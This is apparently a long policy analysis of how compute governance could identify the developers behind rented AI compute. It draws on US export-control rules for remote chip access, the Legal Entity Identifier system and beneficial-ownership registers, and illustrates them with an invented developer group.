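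If a data center starts to provide that much computing to a restricted company after its chips are delivered, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator or owner may need a license even though the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that data centers that were already doing this have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists as unresolved what happens to data centers that apply but do not get a license in time.

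The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule.

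#### What 12 million TPP means

The threshold for a large amount of computing is more than 12 million in "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, a rating that the bureau gives to each type of chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, which explains the factor of two. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in question. According to a calculation in the National Law Review, 758 H100s would exceed the threshold, as would 334 of the newer B200s.

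An installation at the new threshold is small by the standards of the proposals for compute reporting. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would take 60,000 H100s, about 80 times as many as would reach the threshold. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway would also have been far too few for such a run, but at 36,000 TPP each they total 82.9 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

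The two kinds of threshold also measure different things. TPP measures the speed of the hardware, so it stays the same whether a customer uses the chips for a week or a year. An analyst would need the period of use and the utilization to convert TPP into a number of operations. Reports based on the US rule could show who had access to a large cluster, but they wouldn't by themselves show how large a model the customer had trained.

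ByteDance's contract might still be exempt from the license requirement. The rule exempts computing that a data center provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to the bureau. A social media company plausibly needs many chips for that purpose. But public accounts of the Norwegian contract do not establish what ByteDance used the chips for, and using any of them to train a generative model would disqualify the contract.

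#### Which customers the rule covers

The main test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but suppliers have to investigate more than that. They should obtain information on the data center's checks of its own customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. According to the National Law Review, the bureau wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". It may have in mind cases like Sedge Systems, where a search of shareholders would find the founders but miss Tarn AI.

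Law firms describe the result differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the bureau appears to be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the covered customers as those located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled from restricted countries. Under the narrower headquarters test, a Singapore company with a Chinese minority shareholder might have no restricted parent. The supplier would still have to ask about the shareholder, and the instruction to check for ownership sets no minimum percentage. A pool that copied this wording would collect useful information about control, but it would still need to define how much control is enough to link two companies.

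The rule also covers computing "for" a restricted company, so it can apply even when the direct customer is unrestricted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer identifies three situations in which such a customer can trigger the requirement: it trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The first is close to the test of who directs the run and receives the model. The third is much broader. If a Malaysian developer designed and trained a model for its own use, then supplied it to a Chinese company, the Chinese company would have received the model without directing the training. That may matter for an export control, but it wouldn't make the Chinese company the developer.

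The bureau uses another test for an older control, from 2023. It now says this control already applied if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was a data center's main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing. The old and new tests can give opposite results. A Chinese customer using 510 of a data center's 1,000 H100s would have 8.1 million TPP, which is below the new threshold but more than half of the data center's computing. A customer using 2,000 of 10,000 H100s would have 31.7 million TPP, which is well above the new threshold but only a fifth of the data center's computing. Neither test depends on what share of the developer's training run took place in the data center.

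#### When a data center won't identify its customers

The rule's most interesting feature for compute reporting is how it treats missing information. Before a sale, the supplier asks the foreign data center about its customer checks. If the data center declines to answer or can't provide enough information, that counts as a warning sign, and the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the problem, get a license or give up the sale.

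This gives the supplier a reason to demand names and the data center a reason to collect them from its customers in advance, since an incomplete answer can hold up a delivery of chips. The 2024 US draft rule would also have required checks, but providers would have had to build their own procedures and certify them once a year.

The presumption should work best against customers who refuse to explain themselves. If a shell company gives a complete but false account of its owners, there is no obvious gap in the account, so the supplier would need another reason to suspect it. The method also depends on the supplier having something the data center wants, so it would be less effective against an operator that already had all its chips. A change in how that operator used them could still require a license.

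### Which customers and sites to add together

The 12 million threshold applies to access at one data center or across "linked data centers", which are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as though they were one facility. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between two linked data centers.

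The rule is less clear when the customers are separate. Suppose a provider rents 7 million TPP to each of two Chinese companies that have no connection except their country. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve whether to combine them. WilmerHale describes the calculation as counting the access that covered companies receive, which could mean all of them together, for a total of 14 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of a single restricted company and advises data centers to track computing for each customer group, which would give two totals of 7 million.

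Either reading could make sense, depending on the purpose. If the government wants to limit how much computing China can reach through a data center, it should add the two customers together. If it wants to know whether one developer has enough computing for a large training run, it should count them separately unless it finds a link between them. A pool that copied combined figures from export-control reports could make two small developers look like one large one.

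The opposite problem arises when one developer uses several providers. A Chinese company could rent 10 million TPP, or about 630 H100s, from each of three unconnected data centers. It would have 30 million TPP in total, but no data center would pass the threshold. If the developer connected the three sites to train a single model, they might become linked data centers, since digital connections count. Each operator would then need to know about the other two, but might see only its own customer's traffic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says operators with several sites should assess whether the rule treats those sites as one, and that how to add them up is an important subject for comments. That advice doesn't help an operator account for its competitors' sites.

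The National Law Review points out that the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not reach computing that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. The rule also requires information only about customers from restricted countries, so a French or Canadian developer could rent any amount of computing without creating a record of this kind. A general system for reporting large training runs would have to cover both cases.

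### The monthly reports

The same rule creates a regular report that names ultimate parents, although the report covers hardware shipments, not rented computing. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one under this part of the rule if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the bureau receives the required monthly reports.

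Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale both say that the supplier must report. Katten's summary says at one point that the exempt recipients must report, but its more detailed explanation also assigns the duty to the exporter. The reports are due by the first business day of the month after the transaction.

A separate article in the National Law Review (2026) lists what the reports contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These fields are more useful for linking companies than those in the 2024 draft rule on cloud customers, which had no field for a parent. If one subsidiary of an American cloud company bought chips for Malaysia and another bought them for Brazil, the reports should name the same ultimate parent. However, the list includes no company registration number or LEI, so the bureau may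 still have to match the parents by name.

The reports also leave out the people who will later use the hardware. A report on a shipment to an American company's data center in Malaysia can correctly list the buyer, its parent and the number of chips before any cloud customer has opened an account.

### Ownership links and reseller links

No ownership test links a reseller to its customers, because they are connected by a sale. More accurate ownership records would only confirm that Osier Cloud and Tarn AI are independent. The Megaspeed case contains both kinds of link. Alibaba owns Apex, while contracts connect Apex to Megaspeed, which belongs to a separate group.

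An analyst also has to count computing differently for subsidiaries and resellers. If Tarn AI owns all of Tarn Research and the subsidiary trains models only for its parent, the analyst can reasonably assign all of the subsidiary's computing to Tarn AI. But a reseller may have hundreds of customers. Suppose Osier, a reseller, buys 20 × 10^25 operations and sells 2 × 10^25 of them to Tarn AI. If the record only links the two companies, someone could assign the whole amount to Tarn AI, which is ten times too much. The record needs to include the amount Osier sold to each customer and the dates of use. It also needs to show that Tarn AI's purchase is part of Osier's, or the pool will count the 2 × 10^25 operations twice.

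Ownership usually changes slowly enough that a register a few months old is still of some use, but a reseller can gain or lose a customer in a day. The reseller's billing records are the obvious source for its current customers, but the provider may have no right to see them. Katten recommends that data-center contracts prohibit resale to restricted users and include rights to audit customers, suspend them and end the contract. It also mentions that an opaque reseller or broker could trigger the license requirement.

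The presumption of knowledge gives those contract terms some force. If Osier refused to identify its customers, the data center might be unable to satisfy its chip supplier and could lose a delivery. The information would still pass between private companies, and suppliers would only have to be able to show it to the US government. Officials in several countries could find Tarn AI's share only if Osier or its provider reported the end customer and the amount sold, with an identifier for Tarn AI that the other countries also used.

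## What does the Legal Entity Identifier record, and what does it leave out?

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is an obvious candidate for an identifier that countries could share, because it already works across borders. It was introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators wanted to know exactly which companies were parties to a transaction, and many regulators now require it in trade reports. Each LEI links to a record that identifies one company and may also identify its parent. Anyone can download the roughly 3.4 million records for free.

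### Who runs the system and issues the codes

The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), whose members are financial regulators and other public authorities, sets policy for the Legal Entity Identifier. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss nonprofit, runs the system under the committee's oversight. GLEIF contracts with issuers (40 in August 2026) to assign the codes and maintain the records. Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange are among the largest issuers.

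Issuers have less power than banks to check a company. *Using U.S. Business Registry Data to Corroborate Corporate Identity* (Treacy and Okrent, 2023), a Federal Reserve staff paper, explains that an issuer can use public information and whatever the company volunteers, but can't demand private documents. Issuers also compete on price and may charge only enough to cover their costs, which discourages long investigations. No regulator supervises them individually.

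A company can apply to an issuer directly or through an agent. LEI Register, an agent that serves Singapore, charges about S$100 for one year and usually delivers the code within 24 hours. The applicant fills in a form with the company's details, including whether a parent consolidates its accounts, and the issuer checks them against Singapore's company register.

The registration lasts 12 months. To renew it, the company pays again and the issuer rechecks the name, address, status and any parent companies. If the company doesn't renew, its LEI becomes "lapsed", but nobody else receives the code and the company can reactivate it at any time. *LEI renewal* (2026), a guide by another agent, LEI Worldwide, explains that a company that closes gets the status "retired" instead.

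### What the check digits catch

The first four of an LEI's 20 characters identify the issuer, the next 14 identify the company, and the last two are check digits, which let software detect typing errors. The software replaces each letter with a number (from 10 for A to 35 for Z), reads the result as one number and divides it by 97. A correct code leaves a remainder of 1.

The LEI of Voya Ultra Short Income ETF, an American investment fund, is 254900FKI2RDASVD0175, which leaves a remainder of 1. In filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the fund gave its code as 254900FK12RDASVD0175, with the digit 1 in place of the letter I. That version leaves a remainder of 69, so any program that checked the remainder would have rejected it.

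The Voya error comes from *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026), in which the consultancy Tesseract Academy compared the SEC's records with GLEIF's. The consultancy also found errors that the check digits can't catch. The SEC's register listed one fund company, SunAmerica Series Trust, under its investment adviser's LEI, and three other funds under each other's codes. All of these codes were genuine, so they passed the check-digit calculation. Another 11 codes passed it but weren't in GLEIF's database. A government that received LEIs in compute reports would therefore have to look up each code and check that the name matches, as well as test the digits.

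It would also have to make providers fill in the LEI field. Each of the 981,355 entries in the SEC's register has one, but only 773 were filled in when Tesseract Academy checked in August 2026. Of those, 106 didn't contain valid LEIs. The invalid values included telephone numbers, company names and 35 instances of "N/A".

### What a record contains

The Voya fund's public record gives its code, its name and the status "issued", which means the registration is current. It also lists the fund's registration authority (the official source where the fund is registered), which is the SEC's EDGAR database, and the number EDGAR assigned to the fund. An analyst can use that number to find the fund's SEC filings without comparing names.

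A company's record works the same way, usually with a company register instead of EDGAR. The invented entries below show what a record for Tarn Research could contain.

| Field | Entry | Use in a compute report |
|---|---|---|
| LEI | A 20-character code | Stays the same if the company changes its name |
| Legal name and address | Tarn Research Ltd, with its registered address | Lets an analyst check that the code belongs to the named customer |
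| Legal form and jurisdiction | Private company, country A | Shows which country's law applies |
| Registration authority and number | Country A's company register, no. 2041837 | Leads to the official company file |
| Corroboration | Fully corroborated | Shows whether public sources support the details |
| Status and renewal date | Issued, renewal due March 2027 | Shows whether the last check is recent |
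| Direct parent | Tarn AI's LEI | Links the subsidiary to its parent |
| Ultimate parent | Tarn AI's LEI | Links the subsidiary to the whole group |

GLEIF calls the two parent fields Level 2 data, or "who owns whom". Everything else in the table is Level 1, or "who is who". Level 1 is enough to combine the reports on Tarn Research Ltd and TR Compute.

Level 1 data seem to be good for identifying companies but less good for locating them. Treacy and Okrent compared the LEI records of 4,592 entities in Ohio and 3,371 in Massachusetts with state company registers. Ignoring capitalization, names matched exactly for 92% of the Ohio entities and 88% of the Massachusetts entities. Most of the other differences came from punctuation or from names that the register had cut short, and only 2% of names in Ohio and 1% in Massachusetts differed in substance. Addresses matched much less often, with city,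 state and postal code all agreeing for only 54% of the Massachusetts entities and 45% of the 609 Ohio entities that had a business address on file.

These samples probably make the LEI look better than it is. Treacy and Okrent could include only companies whose LEI record contained a usable registration number. Issuers had fully corroborated at least 97% of those records, compared with 76% of all American LEIs at the time.

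Corroboration also depends on the quality of the register. Officials at four state registers told Treacy and Okrent that companies are responsible for the accuracy of their own filings, and that the registers have neither the authority nor the staff to police them. If a shell company registered a false address, an issuer could find the same address in the register and mark the record "fully corroborated".

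### How the LEI defines a parent

The LEI uses the accounting test from the previous section to define parent companies. A company's direct parent is the lowest company above it that includes it in consolidated accounts, and its ultimate parent is the highest one that does.

GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* summarizes the ROC's practical reasons for choosing this definition. The definition applies to companies of every kind, accounting rules have become more similar across countries, and auditors already review how companies apply them. The ROC knew that accountants had designed these rules for investors, not for identifying companies. GLEIF's *Taking the Next Step* quotes the ROC's view that other forms of ownership and control might be highly relevant in later phases, but that the first phase had to be relatively simple. The accounting definition is still in use a decade later.

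A company that doesn't name a parent has to choose a reason. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* describes the permitted exceptions:

- Natural persons: one or more people control the company, with no other company in between.
- Non-consolidating: other companies control it, but none has to include it in consolidated accounts.
- No known person: nobody is known to control it, for example because its shares are widely spread.
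- No LEI: the parent has no LEI and won't get one or let the subsidiary get one for it.
- Non-public: the law, a contract, possible harm or a lack of consent stands in the way of publication.

Tarn AI's companies could use several of these quite properly.

| Company | Likely entry for its parent | Would it lead to Tarn AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn Research, a wholly owned subsidiary | Tarn AI's LEI | Yes |
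| Fell Compute, a joint venture with Brack Power | Non-consolidating | No |
| Sedge Systems, controlled through contracts | Tarn AI's LEI | Yes, unless Sedge reports only its founders |
| Carr Institute, a laboratory that Tarn AI funds | Non-consolidating or no known person | No |
| Osier Cloud, an independent reseller | Its own parent or an exception | No |

If every company followed the rules, a reader could use the parent fields to trace 8 × 10^25 of the 12 × 10^25 operations that went into Tarn AI's models. If Sedge claimed the exception for natural persons, the reader could trace only 5 × 10^25. An issuer that never saw Sedge's contracts with Tarn AI would find that claim plausible.

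The non-public exception is more troubling because a company can use it without saying anything false. Under GLEIF's rules, an entity need not provide non-public information about its relationships to get or renew an LEI. The ROC also later merged five separate reasons for refusing, including "disclosure detrimental" and "consent not obtained", into one, so a user can no longer tell whether a company refused because its parent withheld consent or because it was bound by secrecy laws.

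The committee also dropped a partial solution for parents without LEIs. In a pilot, issuers collected basic details about these parents and gave them temporary identifiers, which only the committee's members could see. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, this roughly doubled the information on parents available to regulators. The committee ended the pilot because it judged that removing duplicates and fixing other errors would cost more than the data were worth. A compute pool would cover far fewer companies, so the same work might be affordable there.

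Even a complete chain of parents ends with a company. Open Ownership, a nonprofit that promotes public ownership data, points out that the LEI system doesn't identify the people who own or control that company, so its data are not beneficial-ownership data.

### Why only 4% of records name a parent

GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for July contains two figures on parents that seem to contradict each other.

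| Records in July 2026 | Number | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| All LEI records | 3,390,204 | 100% |
| Lapsed | 1,187,480 | 35% |
| With "complete" parent information | 3,182,813 | 94% |
| Naming a parent | 140,602 | 4% |

The figures fit together because of what GLEIF means by "complete". As Manolova (2025), in *Transforming Data into Opportunities*, explains, a company's parent reporting is complete if it has either identified its parents or given a permitted reason for not doing so. A company that chooses "non-public" is therefore as complete as one that names its parent. (The 140,602 also includes some foreign branches, whose records name a head office.)

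GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) breaks down what entities reported about their direct parents for the second quarter of 2026. About 4% named a parent with an LEI, 4% had a parent without one, 89% reported no parent under the accounting definition, and 3% said the information was non-public.

The 4% therefore does not measure concealment. A shop owned by two sisters has no corporate parent, and neither do most investment funds, which account for about 160,000 LEI records. The pattern is similar among American government contractors, which must report an ultimate parent when they register and enter their own name if they have none. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, found that 86.3% of those that reported a parent had named themselves.

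For compute reports, the remaining 11% of entities matter more than the 89%, because they should normally include a large developer's subsidiaries. These entities either have a parent or won't say whether they do, and only about 4 in 11 of them named a parent that a user could look up. Some of the 89% may also belong in this group, because companies report these answers themselves and an issuer can't easily prove that a private company has no parent.

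The number of links also looks small beside the size of corporate groups. A database by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the UN's statistics division lists 123,000 subsidiaries for just the 500 largest multinationals. The LEI system has 140,602 records that name a parent, for groups of every size. This suggests that a subsidiary that rented computing would often have no LEI for a pool to use. It doesn't show that subsidiaries broke any rule, because many never trade securities and have had no reason to get an LEI.

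### How accurate are the named parents?

GLEIF gives its data an average quality score of 99.99 out of 100, but the score mostly reflects whether records follow the rules and agree with each other. Manolova describes some of the checks on parent companies. One looks for circular ownership, such as a company that is its own parent's parent. Another tests whether a company and its direct parent lead to the same ultimate parent. Sedge could pass both checks if it consistently named the wrong parent.

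According to GLEIF, issuers had fully corroborated 51.2% of the named direct parents in the second quarter of 2026 and partly corroborated another 6.2%. For the remaining 42.6%, they relied on what the company had told them. Only about 2% of all LEI records have a fully corroborated direct parent. The uncorroborated links may well be true, since a private group might have no public accounts that an issuer could check.

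Users also find errors that the automatic checks miss. Anyone can challenge an LEI record. In July 2026, issuers closed 6,813 challenges and changed the record in 4,656 of them (68%). Users presumably challenge records that look wrong, so this doesn't mean that 68% of all records contain errors.

Treacy and Okrent didn't test parent data, and there seems to be no published test that compares a random sample of LEI parents with an independent source. The closest evidence comes from Gupta's study of American contractors, which compared two official versions of the same registration data for 248 companies that had a separate parent in both. The two versions listed substantially different parents for 18.5% of these companies. Some companies had changed owners between the two versions, some registrations hadn't been updated after a takeover, and some entries were simply wrong. This is a small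 sample from another system, but the LEI faces the same difficulties because it also relies on companies to report changes.

### What a lapsed LEI is still good for

Lapsed LEIs are 35% of all records, or 38% excluding companies that have closed. According to LEI Worldwide, the number of lapsed LEIs has risen every month for four years, from 720,000 in early 2022. The company attributes the lapses to ordinary neglect, such as reminders that go to a former employee. It sells renewals, so it has an interest in making lapses look serious, but its count comes from GLEIF's statistics.

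Tesseract Academy calls adopting LEIs without renewing them "an inventory of expired claims". GLEIF has long argued that critics misunderstand the term "lapsed". WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* reported that Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, said a lapsed LEI was still valid.

A lapsed Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) still identifies the same company, so two compute providers that report the same lapsed LEI are reporting the same customer. The parent field is less dependable. Suppose two people founded Tarn Research, let its LEI lapse in 2024 and sold the company to Tarn AI in 2025. The record would still list Tarn Research as controlled by natural persons, and the issuer couldn't update it until the company renewed the LEI.

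American data show some of this decay. In 2021, issuers had fully corroborated 91% of current US records but only 64% of lapsed ones. In Ohio, Treacy and Okrent found more than 50 companies whose names in the LEI database and the state register had nothing in common, although the registration number still connected them. One company was Acme Lock, Inc. in the LEI database and Woods Hardware Enterprises, Inc. in the state register. Many of these companies had obtained an LEI in 2012 or 2013 and then let it lapse.

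Companies renew their LEIs more often when a lapse has consequences. LEI Worldwide calculates that only 15% of LEIs have lapsed in India, where the central bank ties them to companies' banking obligations.

### Coverage in four countries that matter for compute

The earlier cases involved companies from the United States, China, Singapore and Malaysia, and the LEI covers these countries very unevenly.

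The United States has the most codes of the four, but many are out of date. Tesseract Academy counted 358,275 American records in August 2026, of which 202,698 (56.6%) had lapsed. LEI Worldwide's figure of 60% is higher because it leaves out companies that have closed. American companies may now have more reason to renew, because nine federal agencies, including the SEC, have adopted the LEI as their common company identifier. The rule was due to take effect on October 1, 2026.

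Almost no LEI holders in China renew their codes. LEI Worldwide says that 98,349 of the country's 100,945 LEIs, or 97%, have lapsed. GLEIF's report for the second quarter of 2026 gives a similar non-renewal rate of 97.8% for about 101,000 Chinese LEIs. The two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing, but both imply that China has only a few thousand current LEIs. LEI Worldwide suspects that an issuer once registered a large batch of companies that then had no reason to renew. That would fit with GLEIF's data, in which a single issuer has a larger share of the market in China than in any other market.

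GLEIF is trying to increase the LEI's use in China. It has opened an office in Shanghai, according to A-Team Insight's *Identifiers Body GLEIF Opens Office in Shanghai*. Biometric Update's *GLEIF to help increase global visibility of Chinese companies* reports that GLEIF is also working with the Chinese company database Qichacha to link LEIs to the database's entries. Those links could help analysts find a Chinese company's local records, but only if the company has an LEI.

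Singapore matters because ByteDance's subsidiary Spring and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex are both registered there. LEI Register counts 15,864 Singaporean LEIs in 2026, up from 9,507 in 2021. Singapore is in neither GLEIF's list of the five countries with the highest renewal rates nor its list of the five with the lowest, which implies that between 29% and 66% of its LEIs go unrenewed. WatersTechnology's *Mandating LEIs in Asia*, an old and undated article, counted 252 LEIs in Malaysia, where Speedmatrix is registered. That number has probably grown since, as it has in most countries, but from a very low base.

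### What a signed LEI proves

LEIs are public, so anyone could copy Tarn AI's code onto an order form. GLEIF developed the verifiable LEI (vLEI) to deal with this problem. It is a digital credential that a company and its representatives can use to sign documents.

GLEIF first authorizes an issuer of these credentials. The issuer checks the company and gives it a credential that ties its LEI to a cryptographic key, a secret number that only the company should have. The company can then authorize credentials for individuals, each with its own key and a stated role, such as finance director. When the finance director signs a contract, the recipient's software checks the signature, then the director's credential, then the company's, and so on back to GLEIF.

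A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the contract since it was signed with the director's key, and that the company had authorized the director to act in that role. If a thief signed with a copy of the key, the signature would also look valid until someone cancelled the credential.

This would make it harder for a stranger to open an account with a compute provider in Tarn AI's name. It wouldn't guarantee that the contract was accurate, and the parent information would be no better than in the ordinary LEI record. A shell company with a real director could also produce a valid signature, and Osier Cloud's signature on an order wouldn't show that it was buying for Tarn AI.

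## Can ownership registers show who stands behind a shell company?

The chain of parents in an LEI record ends with a company, so finding the people who own that company requires another source. Many governments now keep beneficial-ownership registers to identify these people. Governments introduced the registers mainly to fight money laundering and corruption, because criminals often use shell companies to hide what they own. In a compute pool, a register would be most useful for linking two customers that belong to the same person but share no corporate parent.

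### What a company has to report

The EU has some of the most detailed rules, which will generally apply from July 2027. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes them article by article. Each company must give its country's central register the names of its beneficial owners and details such as their date of birth, nationality and share of the company. It must report any change within 28 days and check the information at least once a year.

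Anyone who holds 25% or more of a company's shares, votes or other ownership interests, such as a right to profits, counts as a beneficial owner. Someone with a smaller stake, or none, also counts if they can exercise significant influence over the company and impose decisions on it. Under the rules, this is control "via other means", and a company must look for it even if it has already found a large shareholder.

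If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, and the register need not list any of them unless one has control by other means. A threshold of 15% would include all five but would miss ten owners with 10% each.

Owners can also hold their shares through other companies. Suppose a founder owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 30% of a company that rents computing. Multiplying the stakes gives her 18% of the second company:

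0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

A person who controls a holding company counts as a beneficial owner of a shell company if the holding company owns more than 25% of it. She also counts if she owns more than 25% of a holding company that controls the shell company. If she owns 30% of the holding company and it owns 30% of the shell company, she does not count unless she has some other form of control. The US Affiliates Rule requires 50% at every level, so it would miss any of these chains in which a stake is below 50%.

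Some companies have no beneficial owner under these tests, or can't determine one. The register must then contain a statement saying so, with a justification and the names of the company's senior managers. Companies listed on a regulated stock exchange don't have to file. In Malta, the exemption also covers companies that a listed company wholly owns through other companies, according to Mondaq's *Malta's Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026*.

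### Why the names may not lead to the developer

Ownership registers identify people, but a compute regulator would be looking for the developer, which is an organization. This difference matters most when the developer has many investors.

Suppose no investor owns more than 12% of Tarn AI and nobody controls it by other means. Ines Brack owns all of Brack Power, Tarn AI's partner in the joint venture Fell Compute. The table shows who would be named under the EU rules for each of Tarn AI's five sources of computing, and how that would change if its founder, Lena Tarn, owned 60% of Tarn AI.

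| Company | Names if Tarn AI has many small investors | Names if Lena Tarn owns 60% of Tarn AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn Research, a wholly owned subsidiary | Its own managers | Lena Tarn |
| Fell Compute, half owned by Brack Power | Ines Brack | Ines Brack and Lena Tarn |
| Sedge Systems, controlled through contracts | Its two founders | Its two founders, and Lena Tarn if Sedge reports the contracts |
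| Carr Institute, a foundation that Tarn AI funds | Its founders and board members | The same |
| Osier Cloud, an independent reseller | Osier's owner | The same |

None of the owners' names in the middle column leads to Tarn AI. The entry for Fell Compute is misleading, because an analyst who saw only Ines Brack's name would probably assign all of Fell's computing to Brack Power, although two-thirds of it went into Tarn AI's model.

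The registers would work much better if Lena Tarn owned 60%. An analyst could then link 11 × 10^25 operations to her, provided Sedge reported its contracts honestly. That is the same total as under the broad control test, with the same errors.

In 2023, the chief executive of ByteDance's subsidiary TikTok told the US Congress that ByteDance's founder owned about 20% of ByteDance. Under a 25% test, his shares alone would not make him a beneficial owner of Spring, another ByteDance subsidiary. His voting rights or influence might, but someone would have to examine them to find out.

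A shared owner can also lead to a false merge. An investor might own 30% of each of two competing developers and appear in the register for both, and an analyst might then add the two companies' computing together as if they were one customer.

The companies between the customer and its owner are often more useful than the owner's name. Transparency International EU praises Latvia's register for showing the full chain of ownership and identifiers such as dates of birth and passport numbers. A similar entry for Tarn Research could show Tarn AI directly above it, even if nobody owned 25% of Tarn AI. The new EU rules also give approved users a description of a company's ownership or control structure, which could be the most useful part of the file for a compute pool.

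### The UK register before and after identity checks

Since 2016, the UK has published the names of "people with significant control" (PSCs), its term for beneficial owners, in a register that anyone can search for free. For most of that time, the registrar, Companies House, had no power to verify what companies filed. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader.

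In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness reported that nearly 3,000 companies had named a company in a tax haven as their beneficial owner, which the rules did not allow. An analyst who found such an entry could identify the tax haven company but not the person behind it. In the same year, the Financial Action Task Force's evaluation of the UK listed the lack of verified information at Companies House as an area for improvement.

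Identity checks became compulsory for UK company directors and people with significant control (PSCs) on November 18, 2025. They can verify their identity through a government website or an authorized agent such as an accountant. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) explains that nobody can form a company until its directors have passed the check, and that a new company's PSCs have 14 days after its formation to do so. Existing directors and PSCs had about a year to comply, with individual deadlines.

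*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that 55% of directors but only 42% of people with significant control (PSCs) had given Companies House a verified identity by the end of June 2026. Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures showing that Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026. By May, 183,000 controlling shareholders had missed their deadlines.

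The results had improved considerably by November 11, when 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 82.94% of those on the register, which implies that about 2.5 million remained unverified. The verified appointments included 4.54 million for people with significant control. One person can hold several appointments.

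The process also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. These are improvements, but they don't show how accurate the ownership information is. An identity check establishes that the named person exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they own the company. If Lena Tarn paid a cousin to hold her shares in a shell company, the cousin could pass the check with a genuine passport.

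The check also does not cover some groups. In June 2026, Spotlight on Corruption noted that the government had set no timetable for including corporate directors or the officers of companies that control other companies. The second group matters for compute because a developer's subsidiary is normally controlled by another company rather than a person.

Enforcement has been light so far. The first three people convicted in connection with unverified directors were fined between £80 and £307. At the start of November, Brodies knew of no publicized action against an individual person with significant control (*First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification*, 2026). Spotlight on Corruption puts the maximum fine at £2,000. That would hardly deter a customer like Spring, which paid Nscale $24 million for computing in 2025, from hiding its owner, though disqualification or prosecution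 might.

Brodies also points out that an unverified director's decisions remain legally valid. A company with such a director could therefore sign a binding contract for computing while Companies House was still sending reminders. Companies House plans to add a note to the public register when someone misses the legal deadline. A compute provider could then refuse to open an account until the note was removed.

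### Why the EU closed its registers to the public

A 2015 directive required EU countries to set up ownership registers. A 2018 amendment gave everyone access to them, but the Court of Justice of the European Union declared that part of the law invalid on November 22, 2022.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022) covers two cases from Luxembourg. A company and a beneficial owner had separately asked the country's register to restrict public access to their information, and the register had refused. The court reasoned that public access let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances. Anyone could then copy the information and pass it on, which made abuse harder to prevent. The court considered this a serious interference with two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, respect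 for private life and the protection of personal data.

The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even a serious interference, and that public access could help. But it found that opening the registers to everyone went further than was strictly necessary. Under the earlier law, members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest" in the information. The European Commission had argued that this phrase was hard to define, but the court held that the difficulty didn't justify giving everyone access.

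Campaigners for open registers cite discoveries made by outsiders. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how the organization's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Officials might never have searched for that connection, or might have had reasons not to publish it. The court would answer that the branch could show a legitimate interest, so it could have had access under a narrower rule.

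That answer depends on how well the narrower rule works. Transparency International tested it in 14 EU countries and published the results as of September 2025 in *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Sweden granted access immediately, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Hungary took four months and then refused. Ireland refused the same day because the request didn't show that the company had links to convicted people or to assets in a high-risk country. Germany had not answered a request from March. Nearly all the online portals required an electronic ID from an EU country, which shut out most foreigners.

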